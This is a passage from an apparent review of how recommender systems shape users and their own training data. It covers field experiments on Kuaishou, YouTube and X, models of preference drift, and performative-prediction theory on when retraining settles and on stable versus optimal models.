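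The half-and-half setting also affected recall, the share of users' real choices that the system recommended. On the film data, the third design's recall fell by up to 6% over the five rounds when the record contained only its own recommendations, but rose by 24% when half the record came from real choices. The biases remained in this setting but were generally weaker. Including even some behaviour that the model did not generate seems to make a large difference.

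### The sleep-reminder experiment

All of these results come from simulated users. The best field evidence on this kind of loop comes from a campaign to encourage viewers to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In the spring of 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

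From 29 April to 6 May, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one of them. The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18% of the boosted users received a reminder, as did 2% of the others.

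The boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night that week, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include the many users who never got a reminder. For those who saw one because of the boost, late-night use rose by an estimated 93% and total use by an estimated 14%. As expected, users who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no effect. The message may have worked on some people who hadn't used the app late at night in the week before. Among them, the boosted group's late-night use was about 2% lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

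The effect outlasted the campaign, as weekly estimates show:

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week after | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks after | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks after | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks after | +3.6% | No clear effect |

(The campaign-week figures differ slightly from those above because the researchers calculated them from weekly instead of daily data.)

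Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. On their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it showed them few and learned little about that preference, as the news feed did with politics. The boost showed these users a celebrity's videos. They responded well, and the system recorded their responses. Later updates used this data, which remained after the campaign ended, to give them more of what they liked.

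Their mathematical model gives another reason why ordinary use didn't fix the problem sooner. Let θ be the share of celebrity videos that would suit a user best and m the share the feed currently shows. New data move the system's estimate of θ to (1 − ω)m + ωθ, where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. Because changing the feed has costs, the platform does so only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Suppose θ is 10%, m is 2% and the threshold is 1 percentage point. Routine data with ω = 0.05 move the estimate by 0.4 points, so the feed stays at 2%. Campaign data with ω = 0.5 move it by 4 points, so the feed goes to 6%. These figures are invented, and the researchers don't claim to have measured the real threshold.

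### How strong is the case for forced exploration?

The main evidence is that the feed itself changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher in relative terms for the boosted group than for the control group (about 4.07% of the feed, compared with 3.92%). The share for videos on books was 2.4% lower, and the share for those on farming and rural life was 1.5% lower. Across 38 categories, the ones that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos had been getting before the experiment, as we'd expect if the system had updated its estimate of the boosted users' interests.

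Celebrity entertainment, the category the system had supposedly underrated, gained only 0.6% over the same eight weeks, while games gained nearly seven times as much. That's odd if the campaign's main lesson was that these users like celebrities.

Luo and colleagues also consider explanations that don't involve the recommender learning anything. The increase in viewing lasted for weeks and spread to other kinds of video, whereas a novelty effect should have been brief and limited to the reminders themselves. Users also became more likely to watch the videos that the feed offered them, but this happened in almost every category and had no clear link to celebrities, which counts against the idea that the clips worked as advertising for celebrity content. The researchers can't exclude the possibility that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform in general, though they note that viewing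 of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, stayed flat.

They also offer weak evidence from differences between users. Their account predicts the largest change for users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system would have the most left to learn about them. The share of celebrity videos rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two groups that fit this description and by 0.6% or less in the others, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

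Habit seems to be the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The researchers argue that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas here the mix of videos changed. But people can also form a habit of staying up later. After eight weeks, late-night use was still up but total use no longer clearly was, which suggests that people had moved their viewing into the night. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so users who stay up later may get a different mix of videos even if the model has learned nothing from the campaign. The change in the mix, toward games and away from farming, is a plausible difference between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m.

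A lasting difference between the groups after one short clip has to come from what the system recorded about individual users. Both groups use the same underlying model, so anything it learned from the campaign about videos in general would also reach the control group and make the measured effect too small. A lasting effect through user records is plausible, because one reaction can shift a user's embedding noticeably and each new recommendation that follows brings further reactions. But the researchers saw only what the platform recommended and what people watched, and inferred the update from that.

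To find out whether the recommender's learning or a change in users' habits caused the lasting effect, a platform could repeat the campaign and, for half of the boosted users, keep their reactions to the reminders and to whatever they watched next out of the training data and their stored histories. If the recommender's learning was the cause, those users should return to normal soon after the boost ends. If they had simply got used to going to bed later, the effect should last for them too.

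## How recommendations change the people who use them

In the invented news feed, general readers' click rate on sport articles rose from 50% to 70% because they came to like sport. The log could look the same even if nobody's tastes had changed. Suppose half of these readers had always clicked on 70% of sport articles and the other half on 30%, for an average of 50%. If everyone in the second half stops using the app, the click rate among those who remain is 70%. A model trained on the log will show more sport in both cases, although the feed changed readers' tastes only in the first.

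### What can change in a user

The claim that a feed changes its users can refer to their momentary behaviour, habits, preferences or opinions. Momentary behaviour is what someone does with the items on the screen. A reader shown only sport will click on some of it, and may go straight back to politics when the feed offers it again. Habits are when, how often and for how long people open the app. Someone who opens it at breakfast out of routine will click more without liking any article more. Preferences are what people would pick from a full choice of items. Opinions are views about the world, such as whether the city should pay for a new stadium. Opinions and preferences can change separately, so a reader can come to love sport coverage and still oppose the stadium, or change their mind about the stadium after reading an article they hated.

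Changes in habit, preference and opinion need different evidence. Logs record behaviour, so a few months of logs will show a habit. To measure a preference, researchers have to offer users a choice that the recommender didn't arrange, and to measure an opinion they usually have to ask. The sleep-reminder experiment used only logs, which is partly why its results couldn't rule out a change of habit.

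Researchers have to follow the same people over time to tell whether individual users have changed or different people are using the system. The audience can change through new arrivals as well as departures. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) cites earlier work by Shah and colleagues in which the users who arrive later depend on how similar users fared before them.

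### A model in which liking grows with exposure

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's tastes by a list of numbers p, one for each attribute an item can have, and each item by a similar list q. Both are vectors of length 1, so only their direction matters. The user's affinity for an item is the inner product p·q, which runs from −1 (complete dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). After the user consumes the item, their tastes change as follows:

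p ← p + η(p·q)q, then rescale p to length 1

Here η is a positive number that sets how impressionable the user is. The user's tastes move towards an item they like, where p·q is positive, and away from one they dislike, where p·q is negative. Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation.

Suppose a feed keeps showing one item to a reader whose affinity for it is 0.5, with η = 0.1. After one showing the affinity is 0.54, after ten it is 0.83, and after 20 it is 0.97. A reader who starts at −0.5 goes just as fast the other way and ends up detesting the item. In general, if c₀ is the affinity at the start and cₜ the affinity after t showings,

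1/cₜ² − 1 = (1/c₀² − 1) / (1 + η)²ᵗ

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the affinity always ends at 1 or −1, unless it starts at exactly zero.

This makes the recommender's task almost trivial. It doesn't need to find the item that suits a user best, because the user's preferences will shift to fit any mildly liked item it keeps showing. Dean and Morgenstern measure performance by regret, the total gap between the affinity the recommender achieves and the maximum of 1. They prove that if the recommender picks any item the user mildly likes and shows it every time, total regret stays below a fixed limit. For the reader who starts at 0.5, the gaps add up to about 4.5, however long the feed runs.

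If each user gets the item closest to their tastes, people who started out with somewhat different tastes will end up with identical ones. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It differs from polarisation, in which a whole population splits into two camps. Earlier work that they build on found that this kind of user can polarise even when everyone sees the same randomly chosen content, so polarisation in this model doesn't require personalisation.

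A recommender can also be designed to leave users' tastes where they started. Showing the nearest item repeatedly fails, because tastes drift towards it and stay there. A random mix of items can work. For example, if two items lie 30 degrees either side of a user's tastes, showing each half the time pulls those tastes equally in both directions. The proof that a mix works assumes a suitable stock of items and users who become less impressionable with time. It also assumes the recommender has information about the user's original tastes, but in this model it can learn them only by showing items, which changes the tastes.

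### A model in which the recommender assumes fixed tastes

The recommender that Lankireddy and colleagues study is a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from the reward of the option it chose. It assumes that each user has a fixed list of tastes ψ, and that the reward for showing item w is w·ψ plus random noise. It keeps an estimate θ of those tastes, fitted to all the data so far, and shows item k with probability

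exp(a wₖ·θ) / Σᵢ exp(a wᵢ·θ)

The number a sets the balance between exploration and exploitation. At a = 0 the bandit picks at random, and at high values it nearly always shows the item with the best estimate.

If tastes really are fixed, the method works. Lankireddy and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the user's true tastes when there are as many items as taste attributes. They then let the tastes move:

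ψ ← ψ + β(w − ψ)

where β is the user's sensitivity. Unlike Dean and Morgenstern's users, these are drawn towards everything they see, whether they like it or not. The bandit still assumes that nothing is moving. The main finding is that bandits which exploit more can polarise users' preferences, although under some conditions the bandit still learns what those preferences have become.

A case with two topics, simple enough to solve by hand, shows how both can be true. Let x be the weight of sport in a reader's tastes and 1 − x the weight of politics. Once everything has settled, the bandit's estimate matches the reader's tastes, and the tastes match the mix that the bandit shows. This requires

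x = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(2x − 1)))

For any a up to 2, the only solution is x = 0.5, so every reader ends up evenly balanced, even one who started with a strong leaning. Above 2, the balanced solution becomes unstable and two others appear. At a = 4, the reader ends up with 98% sport or 98% politics, depending on where they started and on early luck. The bandit's final estimate is correct in every case, so a platform that checked only the accuracy of its estimates would not detect a problem.

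The two models' results depend on assumptions about how people respond to content, which the proofs don't test. The models even make different assumptions about what happens when someone sees an item they dislike. Both also leave out boredom, which would push people away from whatever they see most, although Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users do tire of very similar recommendations. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real people respond, and in which direction.

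### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a political video, on gun control in one experiment and the minimum wage in the other two, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again straight after it.

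Slanted recommendations changed people's behaviour in the moment. The share of liberal videos people chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so much of the effect may come from which videos were on offer. Slanted recommendations also changed how long some groups stayed on the site. Moderates who started with a liberal video on the minimum wage stayed 7.3 minutes longer, while moderates who started with a conservative video on guns left 4.9 minutes sooner.

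Opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04, and most comparisons showed no detectable shift. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the minimum wage, and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one participant in five moving one step on every five-point question. These results could be due to chance, since the second experiment covered the same issue without reproducing them. But the third had the largest sample, and both shifts went in the direction the filter-bubble theory predicts.

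The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Its 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The growing extremity made no detectable difference, although moderates' views shifted depending on which side's videos they saw.

Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out slow effects or effects on a small, susceptible group. The treatment was also mild, since the two sets of recommendations differed by one video in four and participants made at most four choices. The recommendations didn't depend on anyone's viewing history, so the experiments tested the effect of slanted recommendations but not of a recommender that learns from the person it is influencing.

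### What YouTube offers to people with extreme histories

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, studied the real recommender using automated accounts instead of people. They took 125 viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos, from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing was recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's real history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one chose the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

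On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. It was also larger just after a burst of several far-right videos, so the burst probably reflected a change in what the person wanted rather than a sudden push from YouTube.

In a second test, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist watches. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and they took longer to disappear there for bots with longer far-right histories.

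This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, in early 2023, wasn't pulling such viewers towards the extreme. The study doesn't cover the period before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, or viewing on phones. The bots also ran through months of viewing in two or three days.

A bot has no tastes to change, however, so the study can't measure how recommendations affect people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a user's preference as the gap between what the person watched and what the bots watched. But these people had already been using YouTube, some presumably for years. If its recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos in 2018, that taste would count as the person's own under this definition.

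### Seven weeks on X's algorithm

The best evidence that a platform's own algorithm can change opinions comes from X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active US users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic one or a chronological one showing the accounts they followed. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, only 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

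The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
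| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of the users who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Party allegiance did not shift measurably.

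Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect. A small sample can't explain this null result, which is more precise than the estimate for switching the algorithm on, because about 3,760 people started on the algorithm and only about 1,200 on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Of those who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' sample of accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. People keep following these accounts after the algorithm is switched off, so the accounts' posts still appear in their chronological feeds. The researchers estimate that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by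 conservative accounts.

If that is right, much of the lasting effect is stored in people's follow lists on X. People may have acquired a new taste, or they may have clicked "follow" a few times and never changed the list. Which of these happened hardly matters for the training data, since later feeds draw on the list either way.

Another possible reason for the asymmetry is that the people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and more educated on average, and followed the news more. Reweighting the sample for these differences didn't change the results, but the groups may differ in ways the survey didn't measure. The results also come from one platform over one summer. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 election, found no effect on political attitudes. That is consistent with the X result,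 because the earlier study tested only switching the algorithm off.

### Six months of altered feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. It sent the 30 to 50 posts selected by the platform to one of five alternative rankers, or left them unchanged for the control group. Two rankers moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. The others added reliable news, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or posts likely to appeal to both parties.

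The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five rankers it fell by 0.027 SD. When people rated each party from 0 to 100, the gap between the ratings shrank by about 1.5 points. In the United States this gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. An earlier ten-day experiment on X, by Piccardi and colleagues, changed the gap by 2.1 points.

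The changes in use were also small and differed by platform. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The trial found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

The effect of 0.027 SD is tiny and only just statistically significant. The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, and three showed an effect. Responses also fell from about 16,800 in the first survey to 3,700 in the last, though dropout rates were similar in every group. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to those in earlier experiments. A feed designed to reduce hostility can probably do so a little.

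Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Less polarised users might also share posts that are less polarising, and creators might change what they make. A larger effect is plausible, but the trial couldn't test for it.

### Why the question is hard to settle

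All of this evidence has gaps that a larger sample wouldn't fill. One is that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. The altered feeds made people spend more time on X but report a worse experience across the platforms, so judged by time alone, the change on X would have looked like an improvement. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) in which a recommender that uses engagement to measure value ends up giving its users very little value.

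Users also affect one another, and an experiment that assigns individuals to feeds can miss this. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Facebook experiment that let people tell their friends they had voted. The message led to about 60,000 extra votes from people who saw it and another 280,000 from their friends, so the total effect was more than five times the direct effect. In a trial of recommendations, people in the control group may see posts that people in the treated group have shared, which makes the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller. But interactions between users can also dampen or reverse an effect, so we can't simply scale up every small result.

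Short trials can also miss slow changes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare them to a study that asks smokers to quit for two weeks, which would find that quitting makes people irritable and heavier but miss the benefits to their health. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* describes a trial with 7,750 students on an English-learning app for children in India, where personalised recommendations raised use of one section of the app by 60%. The researchers then followed the system through five months of normal operation, comparing students just above and just below an eligibility threshold. For students who joined in that period, the estimated effect was 2.5 times as large. Habits may have had time to form, or the recommender may have improved as it gathered data. But the students and the method of comparison were also different, so the gap can't be attributed to time alone.

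Perhaps the deepest problem is that nearly everyone in these studies had already been using a recommender. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to testing Duolingo, a language-learning app, by having long-time users stop for a week. They would barely lose any fluency, and it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. An experiment that switches off a feed for seven weeks has the same flaw, because both groups have already been shaped by years of recommendations. The recommender has also adapted, since its record of each user reflects those years.

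The X experiment avoids part of this problem by also switching the algorithm on for some people who started on the chronological feed. But the algorithmic feed was the default, so many of them had presumably used it before. Everyone in the study also read posts by people who had learned what the algorithm rewards.

A platform could run a better experiment by assigning new users, who have no history with it, to different recommenders and keeping whole groups of friends on the same one. It would need to keep the test groups separate for a year or more and survey both the users who leave and those who stay. It would also have to train each test group's model only on that group's data, to avoid the shared log that weakened Kuaishou's first test of OneRec.

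## Where repeated retraining ends up

If a platform gives all its traffic to one recommender and keeps retraining it on the resulting log, the model may eventually settle, or it may keep changing for as long as people use it. Even if it settles, its recommendations may not be good.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace a version of this problem in economics to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that statistics and economic theory alone could not forecast the economy, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote and voters react to it. The resulting share can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so if it varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must match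 the result it causes.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A recommender makes a separate prediction for each person and usually can't get them all right, so Perdomo and colleagues asked when retraining leads to a model that at least best fits the data it produces.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a model. Instead of assuming one fixed distribution of data, Perdomo and colleagues give each model its own, D(θ), which is the data people would produce if the platform deployed that model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on its own data:

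PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

where z is an example and ℓ is the loss. A platform can't observe this for a model it has never deployed. It can retrain on the data it has, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, meaning that no other model would fit that data better. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data it produces.

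An invented feed, adapted from an example in the paper, shows how the two can differ. Half its readers are fans of a topic and half are not. Without the feed's influence, fans would click on 65% of articles about the topic and the others on 35%. But the feed promotes what it predicts people will like, so for every four points its prediction is above or below 50%, the actual click rate moves one point in the same direction from these baselines. The feed has a single parameter, θ, and predicts a click rate of 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for the others. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the response (1 for a click, 0 for none).

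| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans' click rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model (θ = 0.15) | 65% | 68.75% | 0.216 |
| Stable model (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Optimal model (θ = 0.3) | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

Retraining moves the feed from the first model to the stable one, whose predictions are exactly right on average. The optimal model overestimates fans' click rate by 7.5 points and underestimates the other group's by the same amount. It still has a lower loss than the stable model, because these errors push both groups' click rates further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict.

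### The part of the slope that retraining leaves out

The reason retraining stops early is visible in the derivative of performative risk, which Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split into two terms:

∇PR(θ) = average of ∇ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ) + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ) dz

Here p(z; θ) is the probability density of the data under D(θ), and ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. The first term is the effect of changing the model while the data stay the same, and the second is the effect of the model on the data. Ordinary retraining uses only the first term, although slower processes that compare whole models, such as A/B tests, can also account for the second.

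For the stable model in the table, the first term is zero, so retraining would not change it. The second is −0.1, so a larger θ would still reduce the loss. For the optimal model, the terms are +0.15 and −0.15. Lowering θ slightly would improve its fit to the current data but make readers less predictable, and the two effects on the loss would cancel.

Izzo and colleagues designed a method that follows both terms. It uses how the data changed across several recently deployed versions of the model to estimate how the next update will change the data. The method requires an assumption about the mathematical form of the data, and the platform must deploy several versions before the method can start. In one of their examples, ordinary gradient training stops at a parameter value twice the best one.

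For a feed, following the second term means steering people whenever that lowers the loss. The gap between the two groups' click rates would be 30 points if the feed had no influence, and the optimal model in the table widens it to 45. The stable model still widens it to 40, even though ordinary retraining leaves out the second term and so doesn't reward influence.

The possible gain from steering depends on how far a platform can move people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this called performative power, the largest average change in users' data that the platform could cause. Under certain regularity conditions, the extra benefit of the optimal model over one fitted to current data is at most a constant times this power. A small service whose users mostly ignore its suggestions therefore has little to gain from steering, while a dominant one may have a lot.

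A stable model is sometimes also optimal. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts trip times. If it predicts a quick trip, more drivers take the route and traffic slows down. In the paper's version, the trip time has no random part, so the stable model predicts it perfectly and no other model can do better. Clicks are much less predictable, which leaves more room to reduce the loss by changing people.

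### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions, one on people's behaviour and two on the loss:

- **Sensitivity.** If the parameters change by some distance, the data change by at most ε times that distance. The change in the data is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
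- **Strong convexity.** As a function of θ, the loss curves upwards at least as much as a parabola whose second derivative is c, so it has one clear minimum.
- **Smoothness.** A change in the data or the parameters changes the slope of the loss by at most s times as much.

If ε < c/s, the distance to the stable model after t retrainings is at most (εs/c)ᵗ times the distance at the start. In the two-group feed, ε is 0.25 and c and s are both 2, so each retraining removes three-quarters of the remaining distance.

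Retraining can fail if any of the conditions doesn't hold. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 1 gets an outcome of 0, so the next version predicts 0 and gets an outcome of 1, and the cycle never ends. Cut-offs like this are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level. Feeds have cut-offs too, since an item that narrowly misses the list of candidates gets no views. The theorem also doesn't directly cover most modern recommenders, because the loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters.

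Updating more often doesn't remove these limits. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared deploying a new version after every example with collecting many examples before each deployment. Under the same three conditions, both methods converge to the same stable model, and for gradient training the limit ε < c/s is again sharp. In their experiments, deploying after every example generally worked better when the model had little influence on the data, and waiting worked better when it had more.

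Farina and Perdomo found a way to guarantee a kind of stability without assuming anything about how people respond. In the cycle described above, the platform trains each version only on the latest outcome. If it starts with the same prediction of 1 but trains each version on all outcomes so far, its predictions run 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching 0.5. More generally, the platform can use any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If the platform then picks at random among all the versions the algorithm produced, the mixture is stable. Randomising matters because a single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable if the model's influence is strong. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026)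 is a companion paper on finding stable mixtures with few deployments.

Farina and Perdomo suggest that this explains why common training methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. The guarantee covers gradient descent if the loss is convex and the parameters stay within fixed bounds. However, hindsight here is based on the data that the system itself brought about. For example, if a news feed has turned all its readers into sports fans, showing them sport will look like the right choice in hindsight.

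### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, if the loss is strongly convex, every stable model is close to every optimal one:

distance between the two ≤ 2Lε/c

where L is the most by which the loss can change per unit of change in the data. When people hardly react to the model, ε is small and the bound is reassuring. With more influence it can tell us nothing, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show with a model that has one parameter between −1 and 1.

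In their example, θ lies between −1 and 1, every data point z equals εθ, and the loss is −sθz + cθ²/2. With c = s = 1 and ε = 0.75, the convergence condition holds. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to zero, the only stable point. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is lowest at −1 and 1 and highest at zero. Retraining therefore leads from any starting point to the worst possible model. The bound allows the best model to be up to 1.5 from the stable point, which rules out nothing here because no model is more than 1 away.

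The platform would have trouble noticing that retraining is making its loss worse. If it starts at θ = 1, the next version is 0.75, which seems to cut the loss from −0.25 to −0.28 on the existing data. Once the platform deploys that version, the data change and the loss rises to −0.14. The next retraining also looks like an improvement but raises the loss again after deployment. In this example, this happens whenever ε is between half the convergence limit and that limit, so the problem can occur even when retraining converges.

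Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce never contradict them. A platform can check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it improves, but retraining won't reveal a better model that would have produced different data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy. He proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect them, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

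### Can quality survive strong feedback?

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires the model's influence to be small, which is doubtful for a feed that decides what people see. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows strong influence but adds an assumption. He supposes that part of each response depends on something the model can't change, such as the quality of a video. If f is the model's prediction of watch time, actual watch time averages

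αf* + βf

where f* is the stable signal, α its strength and β the strength of the model's influence. The platform trains the model to minimise squared error plus a penalty of δf², which discourages large predictions. Engineers normally use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty limits feedback. Each retraining gives

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

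The table follows a video with a quality of 1, with α = 1 and an initial prediction of 0.

| Retraining | β = 0.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 0 | β = 1.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 | 1.37 |
| Eventually | 2 | Grows without limit | 2 |

The predictions converge if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so when β is 1.5, any penalty above 0.5 makes them converge. They converge to α/(1 + δ − β) times the video's quality. In the first column, that is twice the quality, and the video does get twice the watch time it would get from its quality alone. But if β is the same for every video, all the predictions are off by the same factor, and the feed ranks the videos by quality.

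Hardt illustrates this with a platform where 90% of a click comes from the display ranking and 10% from the item's quality. Retraining still settles on quality eventually, but it may take a while. With β = 0.9 and no penalty, each retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of a bad initial ranking's effect takes about 22 retrainings.

If a platform cares only about the order of its items, it can also rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges to the quality ranking for any positive β, unless the starting predictions are the exact opposite of quality.

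A platform can also use the recursion to measure the model's influence, β. In the first column, the prediction rises by 0.5 at the second retraining and by 0.25 at the third. With no penalty, β is the ratio of the second change to the first, which is 0.5 here. Once the platform knows β, it can calculate the stable signal without waiting for the predictions to converge. This method fails if people's tastes or the model's influence shift between versions, because those shifts also affect the ratio. Retraining can still erase the effect of the starting point in that case, but the predictions may never settle.

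### What the result on quality assumes

Hardt's conclusion about ranking depends on β being the same for every item. Suppose one clip has a quality of 1 and β = 0.8, perhaps because people watch whatever plays automatically. Another has a quality of 2 and β = 0.5, because people tend to seek it out. With α = 1 and no penalty, the prediction settles at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 for the first clip and 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 for the second. The feed ranks the worse clip higher even though both predictions are correct. Hardt notes that when influence differs between items, the stable predictions need not align with the signal.

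A penalty can correct the order in this example. With δ = 1, the first clip settles at 0.83 and the second at 1.33. Any δ above 0.1 would work, but the platform couldn't choose a safe value without knowing how β varies between its items. A penalty just large enough to make the predictions converge may produce a stable ranking in the wrong order.

Hardt's result also assumes that every item keeps getting some exposure and that the platform has enough data to measure each response exactly. The greedy news feed violated the first assumption when it stopped showing politics after ten trials. The result therefore doesn't contradict the simulations in which feedback loops degenerate or make users more alike.

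A more basic assumption is that the model can't change the stable signal. Adding one step to the recursion shows what this rules out. With α = β = 0.5, no penalty and fixed tastes, each prediction converges to the video's quality. If we replace quality with people's liking for the video, and that liking moves a quarter of the way towards the prediction after each round, the outcome also depends on the first prediction. A video that starts with a liking of 2 and a prediction of 0 settles at 1.33 for both. One that starts with a liking of 1 and a prediction of 4 settles at 2 for both. Because the first predictions were wrong, people end up actually preferring the video they originally liked less.

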